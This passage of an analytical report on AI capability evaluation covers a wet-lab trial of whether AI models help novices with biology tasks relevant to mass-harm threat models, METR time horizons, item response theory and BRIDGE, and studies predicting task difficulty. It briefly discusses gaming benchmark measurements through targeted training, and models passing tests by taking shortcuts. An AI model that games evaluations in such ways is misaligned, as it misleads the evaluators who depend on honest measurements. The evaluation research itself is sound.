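
The trial was too small for such a hard task. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

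Models appeared to help more on smaller measures of progress. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21. A novice who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time, but the trial was too short to test this.

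### What an estimate of 1.4 times leaves open

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later estimated an average effect by fitting a statistical model to the results from all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that should contain the true value with 95% probability given the statistical model's assumptions, runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

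Suppose that 20% of novices could complete some new task with the internet alone. The central estimate is that 28% could complete it with a model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The low end would mean that models made novices less likely to succeed, perhaps by sending them in the wrong direction. The team puts the probability of any benefit at 85.5%, so a benefit is more likely than not, but the evidence for one isn't firm.

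The result doesn't exclude meaningful help either. The interval includes a rise from 20% to 52% on one step of a route to mass harm, which would worry almost anyone. Hong and colleagues point out that the interval probably rules out a larger rise. That upper limit applies only to similar people doing similar tasks with models from mid-2025. The team also chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the primary endpoint, although other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar averages.

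The following table compares the trial with the two on-screen studies. AISI reported its odds ratio, and the others are calculated from the percentages.

| Study | What novices had to do | Internet only | With models | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer VCT questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 7.1 |
| AISI | Write a feasible protocol | Not reported | Not reported | 4.7 |
| Hong and colleagues | Grow cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 |
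| Hong and colleagues | Complete the three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The benefit of using a model shrinks as the work gets closer to the threat model. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and time limits, so distance from the laboratory may not be the only reason. Time limits could explain part of the difference, because a model can produce a plan in seconds, which is a large advantage in a single sitting, but people who have eight weeks can find a decent plan on the internet. In the trial, participants with models made their first request for materials sooner but asked for the right materials about as often as the others. CSIS also distinguishes between the two results, treating AISI's as evidence about writing protocols and not about producing anything.

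AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and doesn't mention a group without a model. The trial shows why such a group matters. Growing cells was supposed to be hard for beginners because it depends on skills people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. An evaluator who had watched only the people with models would have greatly overestimated how much the models helped.

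The link between use and success is also hard to interpret, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found no clear link on the one task where they could check, though their estimate is too imprecise to contradict AISI's.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people pick up by doing and watching. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, improving written advice won't help much.

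Another possible reason is that the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, report this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the participants' transcripts. Hong and colleagues had also seen it, mainly in the DNA task, where models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

This is compatible with the models' high benchmark scores. On a benchmark of molecular biology techniques that Zhang and colleagues used, models alone outscored experts by 49.2% to 32.5% but still got about half the questions wrong. An expert may recognise a wrong answer and ask again, while a novice is more likely to act on it and lose days of work. Comparing models with experts on difficult questions therefore doesn't show how often a model will mislead someone who can't check its answers.

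The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If wrong advice held the novices back, newer models could help them much more. A graphic by Rodriguez and colleagues shows the accuracy of models' advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026. It includes a case in which a 2026 model made the right choices and an older one made the wrong ones. This is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models. But the graphic shows only that the advice improved, and the trial was designed to test whether novices could turn good advice into finished work.

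Evaluators could learn more by giving new models the questions that novices asked in 2025. This would be far cheaper than another trial, and the questions would include vague and incomplete ones, which VCT leaves out. It couldn't show what the novices would have done with better answers, so an evaluator making a claim about completed work would still need a new trial. That trial would need at least 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as before, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the 6.6% seen in 2025. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce that number.

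### Whose skill the trial should measure

The participants may also have got less from the models than other people would. Two in five of those with access to models never uploaded an image, even though the models could interpret photographs of an experiment. Some hardly used the models. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained novices, while their trial may understate what more practised users could achieve.

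Whether this is a flaw depends on the threat model. People with four hours of training are about right, or even slightly too skilled, to represent an ordinary person who asks a chatbot for help. But the trial tested the wrong level of skill if the concern is someone who spends a year preparing. That person could also study at home, which the trial's rules forbade, and would probably be more determined than a paid volunteer.

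Other conditions made the work easier than it would be in reality. The team supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and let participants do them separately instead of combining them into one process. Someone acting in secret would have to find a space, obtain the materials and avoid attention. Those obstacles would remain even if the trial had found that the model helped a lot in the laboratory. The trial therefore can't show that a novice with a model could complete the whole route.

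Novices may not be the right people to study. In CSIS's account, actors already have some of the resources they need when they first turn to a model. An expert with a laboratory needs only a little more. In August 2026, for example, researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of the designs and found 16 that worked. This took expert staff, purpose-built models and extensive laboratory screening. The work was well beyond what the novices attempted, but it doesn't measure uplift because nobody tested what the same team could have done without the models.

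Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, so that one succeeds on average. If models make each novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the average rises to 1.4. Suppose there are also ten experts, each with a 20% chance, so that two succeed on average. If models make each expert 1.2 times as likely to succeed, that average rises to 2.4. Models add 0.4 expected successes in each group, although they give the experts half as much relative help. Nobody knows the real numbers, so evaluators can't dismiss either group.

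A trial with experts would need a different endpoint, since many of them could finish the novices' tasks without help. It could measure how much time a model saves them, or whether the model lets them complete a project they would otherwise have failed. VCT may also be a better guide for experts than for novices, because its questions are framed as coming from someone who can spot the problem and describe it in technical terms, as a trained virologist can.

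## Human completion time as a predictor of which tasks fall first

Evaluators want to know which tasks models will pass next, so that they can prepare for a dangerous ability before it arrives and notice when a model passes a harder task before easier ones. For this they need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the results they are trying to predict. They usually use the time a person needs to complete the task.

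### Cybench's 11-minute limit

Capture-the-flag competitions record how long the first team takes to solve each challenge. Zhang and colleagues, who built Cybench, used this first-solve time to rate the difficulty of its 40 tasks. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Some earlier collections instead relied on points that organisers assigned before the event, which are only guesses about difficulty.

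In a 2024 evaluation, eight models each made one attempt at every task. No model solved a task that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 11 minutes. First-solve time predicted failure better than success. All eight models failed the same 27% of the tasks within the 11-minute limit, and only 31 of the 320 attempts across all tasks succeeded.

Help let the models solve tasks with longer first-solve times. When Zhang and colleagues broke the tasks into smaller questions, GPT-4o solved a task with a first-solve time of 52 minutes. With those questions, a better connection to the command line and three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a task with a first-solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes. The researchers also warn that times from different competitions are hard to compare.

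The limit no longer holds, since Claude Opus 4.8 solved most of Cybench's medium-difficulty tasks in Kouremetis and colleagues' 2026 tests. Because so many solutions have been published, new results on Cybench are poor evidence of whether first-solve time predicts the order in which models solve tasks.

### Fitting a 50% time horizon

METR uses human completion time as a general scale for measuring AI ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person less than a minute, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are research problems rated at eight hours each.

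METR then timed skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's rating is normally the geometric mean of the successful attempts, but for 21 tasks METR's researchers had to estimate the time. Each model tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

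Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Over the whole range of tasks, the logarithm of human completion time accounts for 83% of the variation in the tasks' average success rates (R² = 0.83). Each doubling of human time lowers the average success rate by about 7 percentage points. Models also tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73, as expected if much the same things make tasks difficult for different models.

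But the tasks span an enormous range of human completion times. In a discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of the method, a reader refitted the line without the single-step tasks. The slope hardly changed, but R² fell to 0.51. A member of the METR team correctly replied that a narrower range naturally lowers R², because other differences between tasks then account for more of the variation. Evaluators can therefore use human time to separate ten-second tasks from ten-hour tasks very well, but it is a much less reliable guide to whether a model will solve a particular one-hour task before a particular three-hour one.

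Near a model's horizon, human completion time doesn't reveal which tasks the model will pass. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements, puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average over tasks with very different success rates.

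Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that pace, going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, or about 20 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024, in which case the same increase would take a year.

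### Messy tasks and unfamiliar code

Two tasks can take people equally long and still differ in how hard they are for models. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", including novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, performance improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

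If that continues, messiness delays success without preventing it. For example, if a messy one-hour task is as hard for a model as a clean four-hour task, models will solve it two doublings later than a clean one-hour task, which is about 14 months at the original pace.

The delay could be longer in real attacks. Even the messier tasks in METR's collection have automatic scoring and involve no other agents, and a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few of them. An intruder in a company's network faces defenders who respond, and one mistake may give the intruder away.

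The rating also depends on whom METR times. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors issues from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and in one case 81 minutes instead of 5. Three models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The experiment covered only five issues, but it suggests that METR's scale reflects how long tasks take people who are new to a project. An evaluator who asks an experienced insider how long a task takes, then compares the answer with a model's horizon, will expect the model to succeed too early. At the original pace of progress, a 5- to 18-fold difference in completion time corresponds to 16 to 28 months.

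Human time is an even weaker guide across fields. METR studied other domains, including self-driving and computer use, with less robust data and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore solve an eight-hour programming task long before a ten-minute task of another kind.

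### The 16-hour ceiling

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements on 8 May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. If a model passes nearly everything, the task length at which its success would drop to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so METR has to extrapolate. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had this problem too.

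Human completion times are also least certain for long tasks. People often failed these tasks, and METR bases its time ratings mostly on successful attempts, which are probably the quicker ones. Kwa and colleagues think the ratings for long tasks may therefore be too low.

METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026. METR (2026) reports new estimates for 14 models, most of them within the earlier confidence intervals. This is some evidence that the older results didn't depend on a few odd tasks, but it doesn't show that the estimates are reliable for models too capable for the tasks to measure.

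### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Timing people is slow and expensive. Item response theory (IRT) offers a way to estimate difficulty from models' results alone. The two-parameter version gives a model's chance of passing a task as:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The model's ability is *θ* and the task's difficulty is *b*. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. If *a* is zero, every model has the same chance, so the result provides no information about ability.

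Discrimination can help find faulty tasks. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this model to the results of 102 language models and found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. A more capable model has little or no advantage on a question if its key is wrong.

METR's formula has the same shape as the one in item response theory (IRT), but it uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and gives each model its own slope. IRT gives each task a difficulty and a slope, called its discrimination, and estimates both from the table of passes and failures. The resulting scale has no natural units. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predictions, so a difficulty of 2 means nothing until someone ties the scale to something familiar.

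### How BRIDGE converts difficulty into hours

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tied it to human time. They fitted one two-parameter model to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. They had results for 51% of the possible pairs of model and task, and counted each as a pass or a failure. For the tasks that METR had timed, they then fitted a straight line:

$$\log(\text{human time}) = \text{intercept} + \text{slope} \times b$$

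The line has an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of *b* corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time.

Suppose *a* = 1 and a model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task. A task one unit easier takes a person 60 ÷ 2.26 minutes, or about 27, and the model's chance on it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A two-hour task is log 2 ÷ log 2.26 = 0.85 units harder than the one-hour task, so the model's chance on it is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or 30%.

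The value *a* = 1 is only for illustration. Liu and colleagues report a discrimination of 1.10 for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and 3.92 for METR's tasks, which makes a large difference:

| Discrimination | 27-minute task | One-hour task | Two-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (example) | 73% | 50% | 30% |
| 1.10 (GDPval) | 75% | 50% | 28% |
| 3.92 (METR) | 98% | 50% | 3% |

The last row doesn't agree with METR's own curves, though it looks like a very precise forecast. At a discrimination of 3.92, a model with a 50% chance of success on one-hour tasks should have an 80% chance on tasks of about 45 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put this model's 80% horizon at 10 to 15 minutes.

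Much of the gap probably arises because *b* measures a task's difficulty for models, which human time predicts only roughly. Suppose estimates of *b* from human time are two units too high for half of all 27-minute tasks and two units too low for the other half. The first half are then three units below the model's ability, and the second half are one unit above it. With *a* = 3.92, the model passes nearly all of the first half and 2% of the second, so its overall pass rate is about 51%, not 98%. This resembles GPT-5's results near its horizon, where it always passed some tasks and always failed others.

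Another likely reason is that Liu and colleagues counted a model as passing one of METR's tasks if it succeeded in at least half of its attempts. A model that succeeds 60% of the time then gets the same result as one that always succeeds, which makes the curves steeper.

An evaluator who knows only how long a task takes people should therefore use METR's flatter curve, because the steeper one applies only when the task's difficulty is already known from other models' results.

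### BRIDGE on other benchmarks

Liu and colleagues used the line to estimate human times for tasks that METR hadn't timed. They could compare these estimates with recorded human times or human judgments on only two of the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Human times to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Four bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours | Median estimates rise from band to band |
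| Cybench | First-solve times | R² of 0.45, with 92.3% of estimates between half and twice the recorded time |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | None | Winning a medal takes longer than submitting a valid entry |
| GDPval (work from 44 occupations) | None | Most common estimates are about 4 to 15 minutes |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the estimates were closer to the human times than estimates based on raw success rates or made by language models that read the task descriptions. The MLE-bench result is reassuring, but it was an easy test to pass, since a medal obviously takes more work than a valid entry.

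The GDPval estimates look too short. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed those tasks to reflect their real work, and little of that work can be done in ten minutes. The short estimates may be due to the scoring, because a language model graded the work without an expert's answer to compare it with. A lenient grader would make the tasks look easy, and BRIDGE would then estimate short human times for them.

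BRIDGE can also overestimate human completion time on SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject correct patches. If nearly every model fails a task for that reason, IRT gives it a high difficulty, which BRIDGE converts into many hours of human work, even though a person might fix the fault in half an hour and fail the same test. Some of BRIDGE's estimates for this benchmark run to 64 hours.

The benchmarks also have few tested models in common. Only GPT-4o has results on both METR's tasks and Cybench, and no model has results on METR's tasks and either MLE-bench or GDPval. Six models have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, so the common scale depends heavily on SWE-bench Verified, which has known faults. When Liu and colleagues deleted up to 70% of their results to test the effect of missing data, the order of difficulty hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.94). But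 they deleted results at random, whereas the real gaps follow a pattern. For example, no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has results on METR's tasks.

A single scale may not suit such different benchmarks anyway. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with one scale for six question-answering benchmarks than with a separate scale for each.

Liu and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every six months and that the best models in late 2025 had reached roughly two hours. They present this as independent support for METR's trend. It is partly independent, because most of the newer models' results come from other benchmarks. But the scale is based on METR's human completion times, and Liu and colleagues justify the straight line by assuming that horizons grow exponentially, as METR found. Their two-hour estimate is also much lower than METR's. A commenter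 on *How to game the METR plot* quotes METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, which is wide enough to include two hours.

### Training on a few influential tasks

*How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress in 2025 took place in the range of one to four hours, where METR's original collection had only 14 tasks. METR keeps most of its tasks private but has published descriptions of their topics, and many in this range are cybersecurity competitions or machine-learning work. A developer could collect or generate similar problems and train on them. The essay doesn't accuse any company of doing this to raise its horizon. Companies want better programming and research agents anyway, so they may train on the same topics without considering METR.

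A few tasks can have a large effect because those near a model's ability are the most informative. In IRT, the information a task provides about ability is:

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

With *a* = 1, a task provides 0.25 units of information if the model has a 50% chance of passing it, but only about 0.05 if the chance is 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 59 minutes, even though it passed around 60% of the METR tasks that take humans one to two hours, because it failed all six that take two to four hours.

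Two more passes out of the 14 tasks in that range would raise the model's success rate there by 14 percentage points. If a model's 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, its success rate near 50% falls by about 15 points with each doubling of task length. The two passes would therefore nearly double the estimated horizon if it depended on those 14 tasks alone. At the original pace, a doubling took seven months. The real effect would be smaller, because results on shorter and longer tasks also determine the curve.

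METR staff disputed some of the essay's other points. One showed that the trend stays exponential with a different curve in place of the logistic one, and a reader got a similar trend with a method that assumes no particular curve. But one of the original paper's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the main reasons people misread time horizons. The objection is therefore stronger against a single model's horizon than against the growth trend over six years.

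Targeted training can build real ability. If a model learns to solve unfamiliar security challenges by practising on similar ones, that ability may be exactly what a cyber threat model requires. Such training still upsets the order that human completion times predict, because models may master long tasks in subjects that companies train on before short tasks in subjects they neglect. Developers can also hold an ability back by limiting training. The essay's author suspects, without direct evidence, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the two-to-four-hour tasks because most were security challenges and Anthropic was cautious about training on those.

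The essay also reproduces the upward trend using only each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, without data on which tasks the model passed. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore get similar horizons even if one passes the short tasks and the other passes a mixture of short and long ones. Evidence that tasks fall in order of human completion time has to come from results on individual tasks, because a rising horizon alone doesn't show it.

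### Tasks that are hard for people but not for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that human measures of a question's difficulty often don't match its difficulty for language models. They used item response theory to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, based on the results of thousands of models, and compared the ranking with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

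Two differences could explain why this result seems to contradict BRIDGE's R² of 0.81. First, Kordi and colleagues used school grades instead of human completion times. A school grade reflects when pupils usually learn something, which may have little to do with how long an adult needs to answer. Second, their questions are short, so they cover a much narrower range of completion times than METR's tasks, which take from seconds to many hours. A narrower range weakens the relation even when human time is the measure, as the refit without METR's single-step tasks showed.

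The two findings are compatible if human time captures broad differences in difficulty and misses finer ones. A task that takes a person all day usually has many steps, and a model can go wrong at any of them. Between two tasks of similar length, it may matter more whether the model is familiar with the software or whether the task depends on reading a diagram. Evaluators should therefore expect some out-of-order successes even without cheating. For example, if 80% horizons are one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, METR's curve gives a model about a 28% chance of passing a task rated at three times its 50% horizon.

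### Tasks that no model has solved

Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that all their models had failed, because IRT can't estimate the difficulty of such tasks reliably. If every model fails, the data fit better and better as *b* increases:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = \prod_j \left[1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta_j - b)}}\right] \rightarrow 1 \quad \text{as } b \rightarrow \infty$$

Here *θⱼ* is the ability of model *j*. The results show that the task's difficulty probably exceeds the best model's ability, but not by how much. Any finite estimate of the difficulty therefore depends mostly on prior assumptions about typical difficulties. A task that the next model will solve can have the same results so far as one that will remain unsolved for five years.

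The exclusion was reasonable for estimating human times, but it makes the Cybench result look like a better forecast than it is. If a challenge took the first team ten minutes and every model failed it, a prediction based on human time would have been badly wrong, but the analysis would have dropped that challenge. There were such cases in 2024, when all eight of Zhang and colleagues' models failed the same tasks, which made up more than a quarter of those within the 11-minute limit.

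Liu and colleagues' figure of 92.3% narrows down how many tasks they excluded. With at most 40 tasks, it is possible only if 12 of 13, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39 estimates fell within the range, which means they excluded 27 tasks, 14 or one. If every excluded task were counted as a miss, the share within the range would fall to 30%, 60% or 90% respectively.

BRIDGE also starts with models' results and infers how long people would take, which is the reverse of a forecast. To predict which unsolved task models will solve next, an evaluator has to start with the human time, convert it into a difficulty and compare that with the abilities of future models. Scatter around the line relating human time to difficulty makes the predicted date uncertain. If the difficulty estimated from human time is off by two units, the task behaves as if it were about five times longer or shorter than its rating. If the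 length of tasks that models can complete doubles every six months, the forecast is then off by about 14 months in either direction.

A proper test would fix the method before running the models. Evaluators could time people on private tasks that no current model solves, publish the predicted order, and run each new model as it appears. They would still have to check whether models passed by taking shortcuts or failed because the tests were broken. They would also need people to attempt tasks that take days. METR has the fewest timings for tasks of that length, and the best models still fail most on them.

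## Predicting difficulty before any model tries the task

Timing people on tasks that take days is expensive, and running models costs money too. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. It is one of three 2026 studies that try to predict a task's difficulty from material that exists before any model attempts it, such as the instructions, the surrounding code or the task author's solution. Accurate predictions, like human completion times, would help evaluators forecast the order in which models will solve tasks and spot possible shortcuts.

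### What the three studies use as inputs

Ge and colleagues used four programming benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and GSO (making programs run faster). They first estimated each task's difficulty from agents' results, using a simple version of item response theory in which an agent's chance of success depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty. They then trained a linear formula to predict that difficulty from two kinds of features.

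Some features are ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 read each task's problem statement, tests and reference solution, then rated qualities such as how much specialised knowledge the task needs and how complex the fix is. GPT-5.4 explored the repository and rated, for example, how widely the fix was likely to be spread across files. The other features are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's content.

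Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, cover far more ground: 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, attempted by 497 agent configurations (combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools). They don't use reference solutions. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes out some reasoning about the task, and smaller open models read it. At each point, the researchers measure how uncertain a small model is about the next token:

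$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability the model gives to token *v*, and *H* is the entropy. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, *H* is 0.69. If it gives one 0.99 and the other 0.01, *H* is 0.06. The full formula combines the average entropy, how entropy rises and falls over the text, disagreements between five small models, embeddings, and facts about the benchmark and the format of the task.

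In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) use fixed rules rather than a language model to measure 54 properties of the reference patch, the repository and the issue text, so anyone can reproduce these features exactly. Their data cover 45,769 programming tasks but only one agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, which attempted each task 4.8 times on average.

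| Study | Tasks held back for testing | Baseline | Result | Most useful inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | A random fifth at a time, within each benchmark | AUC 0.66 to 0.73 | AUC 0.76 to 0.84 | Varies: tests and solution on SWE-bench Verified, solution on GSO |
| Krsteski and Meyer | A random fiftieth at a time | Rank correlation 0.09, from text length | Rank correlation 0.40 | Entropy |
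| Al-Haque and Johnson | A random fifth | AUC 0.50 | AUC 0.86 | Lines deleted, number of separate edits and distance between them |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order of difficulty is exactly right, and 0 means it is no better than a random order. In a separate comparison of statistical methods, Krsteski and Meyer put 68% of pairs of tasks from the same benchmark in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

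The reference solution is often one of the most useful inputs. On GSO, ratings based on the problem statement alone gave an AUC of 0.71, no better than the baseline. Adding the repository, tests and solution raised it to 0.77. In Al-Haque and Johnson's study, patch features alone reached 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the wording of the issue. Wording had more influence on tasks of medium difficulty, where at least one wording feature was among the five strongest influences for 70% of predictions.

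This limits what the methods can do for some threat models. The formula's most informative input is a solution to the task, which is available when someone has planted the flaw in a test application. Nobody has a solution for an unreported flaw in real software, so a difficulty prediction would have to do without that input.

### A high AUC without knowledge of the tasks

The AUC figures of 0.84 and 0.86 look similar, but they aren't comparable. When a study includes many agents, a formula can get a high AUC by knowing which agents are strong. Krsteski and Meyer show this with the definition of AUC. Suppose agent *a* succeeded on task *t* and agent *a′* failed on task *t′*. With abilities *θ* and predicted difficulties *b̂*:

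$$\text{AUC} = P(\theta_a - \hat{b}_t > \theta_{a'} - \hat{b}_{t'})$$

If the formula predicts the same difficulty for every task, the two difficulties cancel, and the AUC is the chance that the successful agent is the more capable of the two, which is usually well above one half. On their data, this uninformative prediction had an AUC of 0.715. Giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUC to 0.806, even though it couldn't distinguish between tasks from the same benchmark.

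Ge and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by using each agent's average success rate as their baseline. A fair summary of their result is therefore the share of the gap they closed between that baseline and the upper limit, set by a formula that is given each task's fitted difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, the baseline scored 0.718, their prediction 0.841 and the upper limit 0.945, so they closed 54% of the gap. They closed 41% on SWE-bench Pro, 35% on GSO and 30% on Terminal-Bench.

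Al-Haque and Johnson study only one agent, so 0.50 is the right baseline for their AUC. But they split the data by task, and their tasks come from 1,553 repositories with about 29 tasks each, so most repositories probably appear in both the training and test data. A formula could then use the number of files and folders to identify a repository in which the agent usually succeeds. This may partly explain why repository features alone reached an AUC of 0.84. Splitting the data by repository would show how much of the accuracy carries over to unfamiliar code.

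### New tasks, new models, new benchmarks and later dates

Predicting results on a new task is a different problem from predicting what a new model will do. The studies tested some kinds of prediction but not others:

| What the formula hasn't seen | Ge and colleagues | Krsteski and Meyer | Al-Haque and Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks in a familiar benchmark or collection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
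| A new pairing of a known model with known software | Yes | No | No |
| A new model | No | No | No |
| A whole benchmark | Yes, two | Yes, each of 17 in turn | No |
| All models released after a given date | No | No | No |

Accuracy was highest for new pairings of known models and software, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.93. That is useful for saving money on evaluations, but the formula was fitted using the same model's results in other software.

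Predictions were much worse for benchmarks entirely excluded from training. Ge and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO after training on the other three benchmarks, against baselines of 0.57 and 0.64. They recommend treating these predictions as coarse first estimates. Krsteski and Meyer's rank correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.23. The correlation also varied so much between benchmarks that the predicted order must have been close to useless on some.

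None of these splits separates the data by date. A test of real forecasting would use only tasks and results available by a set date, then check the predictions against models released later. A random split of tasks lets in future information because the difficulties used to fit the formula depend on results from every model in the data, including the newest. Holding back one benchmark also lets in future information if the training data include benchmarks published after it.

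The language models that produce the features are another source of leakage. Suppose someone tests the method by pretending it is early 2024, but rates the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Its training data may include the solutions, or articles about which tasks models found hard. A fair test would need a rating model whose training data end before the chosen date. Fixed counts of files and edits don't have this problem.

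A random split also tests the wrong part of the difficulty scale. Most held-out tasks resemble ones that some agents have already solved, whereas a forecast concerns tasks that every current model fails. The formula has to extrapolate beyond its training data to predict the difficulty of those tasks, and ranking easier tasks accurately doesn't show that it can.

Forecasting the order in which models will solve tasks is simpler than forecasting the dates. In the version of item response theory that Ge and colleagues use, an easier task is easier for every model, so one list of predicted difficulties gives the order for all future models. Forecasting dates also requires knowing how fast ability will grow. However, a single list can't represent a new model that is unusually good at one kind of task.

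Krsteski and Meyer recorded release dates for the models and, where available, the tasks in their data, so someone could repeat their study and split the data by date. The UK AI Security Institute has a cleaner set of results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, with the same software and limits. A forecaster could train on the first two models from each company and predict which tasks the third would newly solve.

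McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks, and solved them more reliably, when they could use many tokens. Evaluators would expect this pattern from growing ability, but it describes the order in which models solved tasks only after they had tried them. The study's token limits were 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones, and scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limit. If evaluators give a new model a larger token budget than they gave its predecessor, the budget, rather than greater ability, may explain why the new model solves a task that its predecessor failed.

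### A set of forecasts from 2016

None of the three studies published an order of tasks by predicted difficulty and then tested it on new models. Liu and colleagues, who built BRIDGE, forecast how long a task the best models will be able to complete, but not which particular task they will complete next.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach narrow milestones. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the median forecasts with what had happened. The experts had expected AI to reach 9 milestones by then, and he judged that it had reached 10.

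He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19, or 0.21 in another edition of the analysis by Levermore (2023). They would have scored 0.26 if they had forecast every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, so their overall sense of timing was fairly good.

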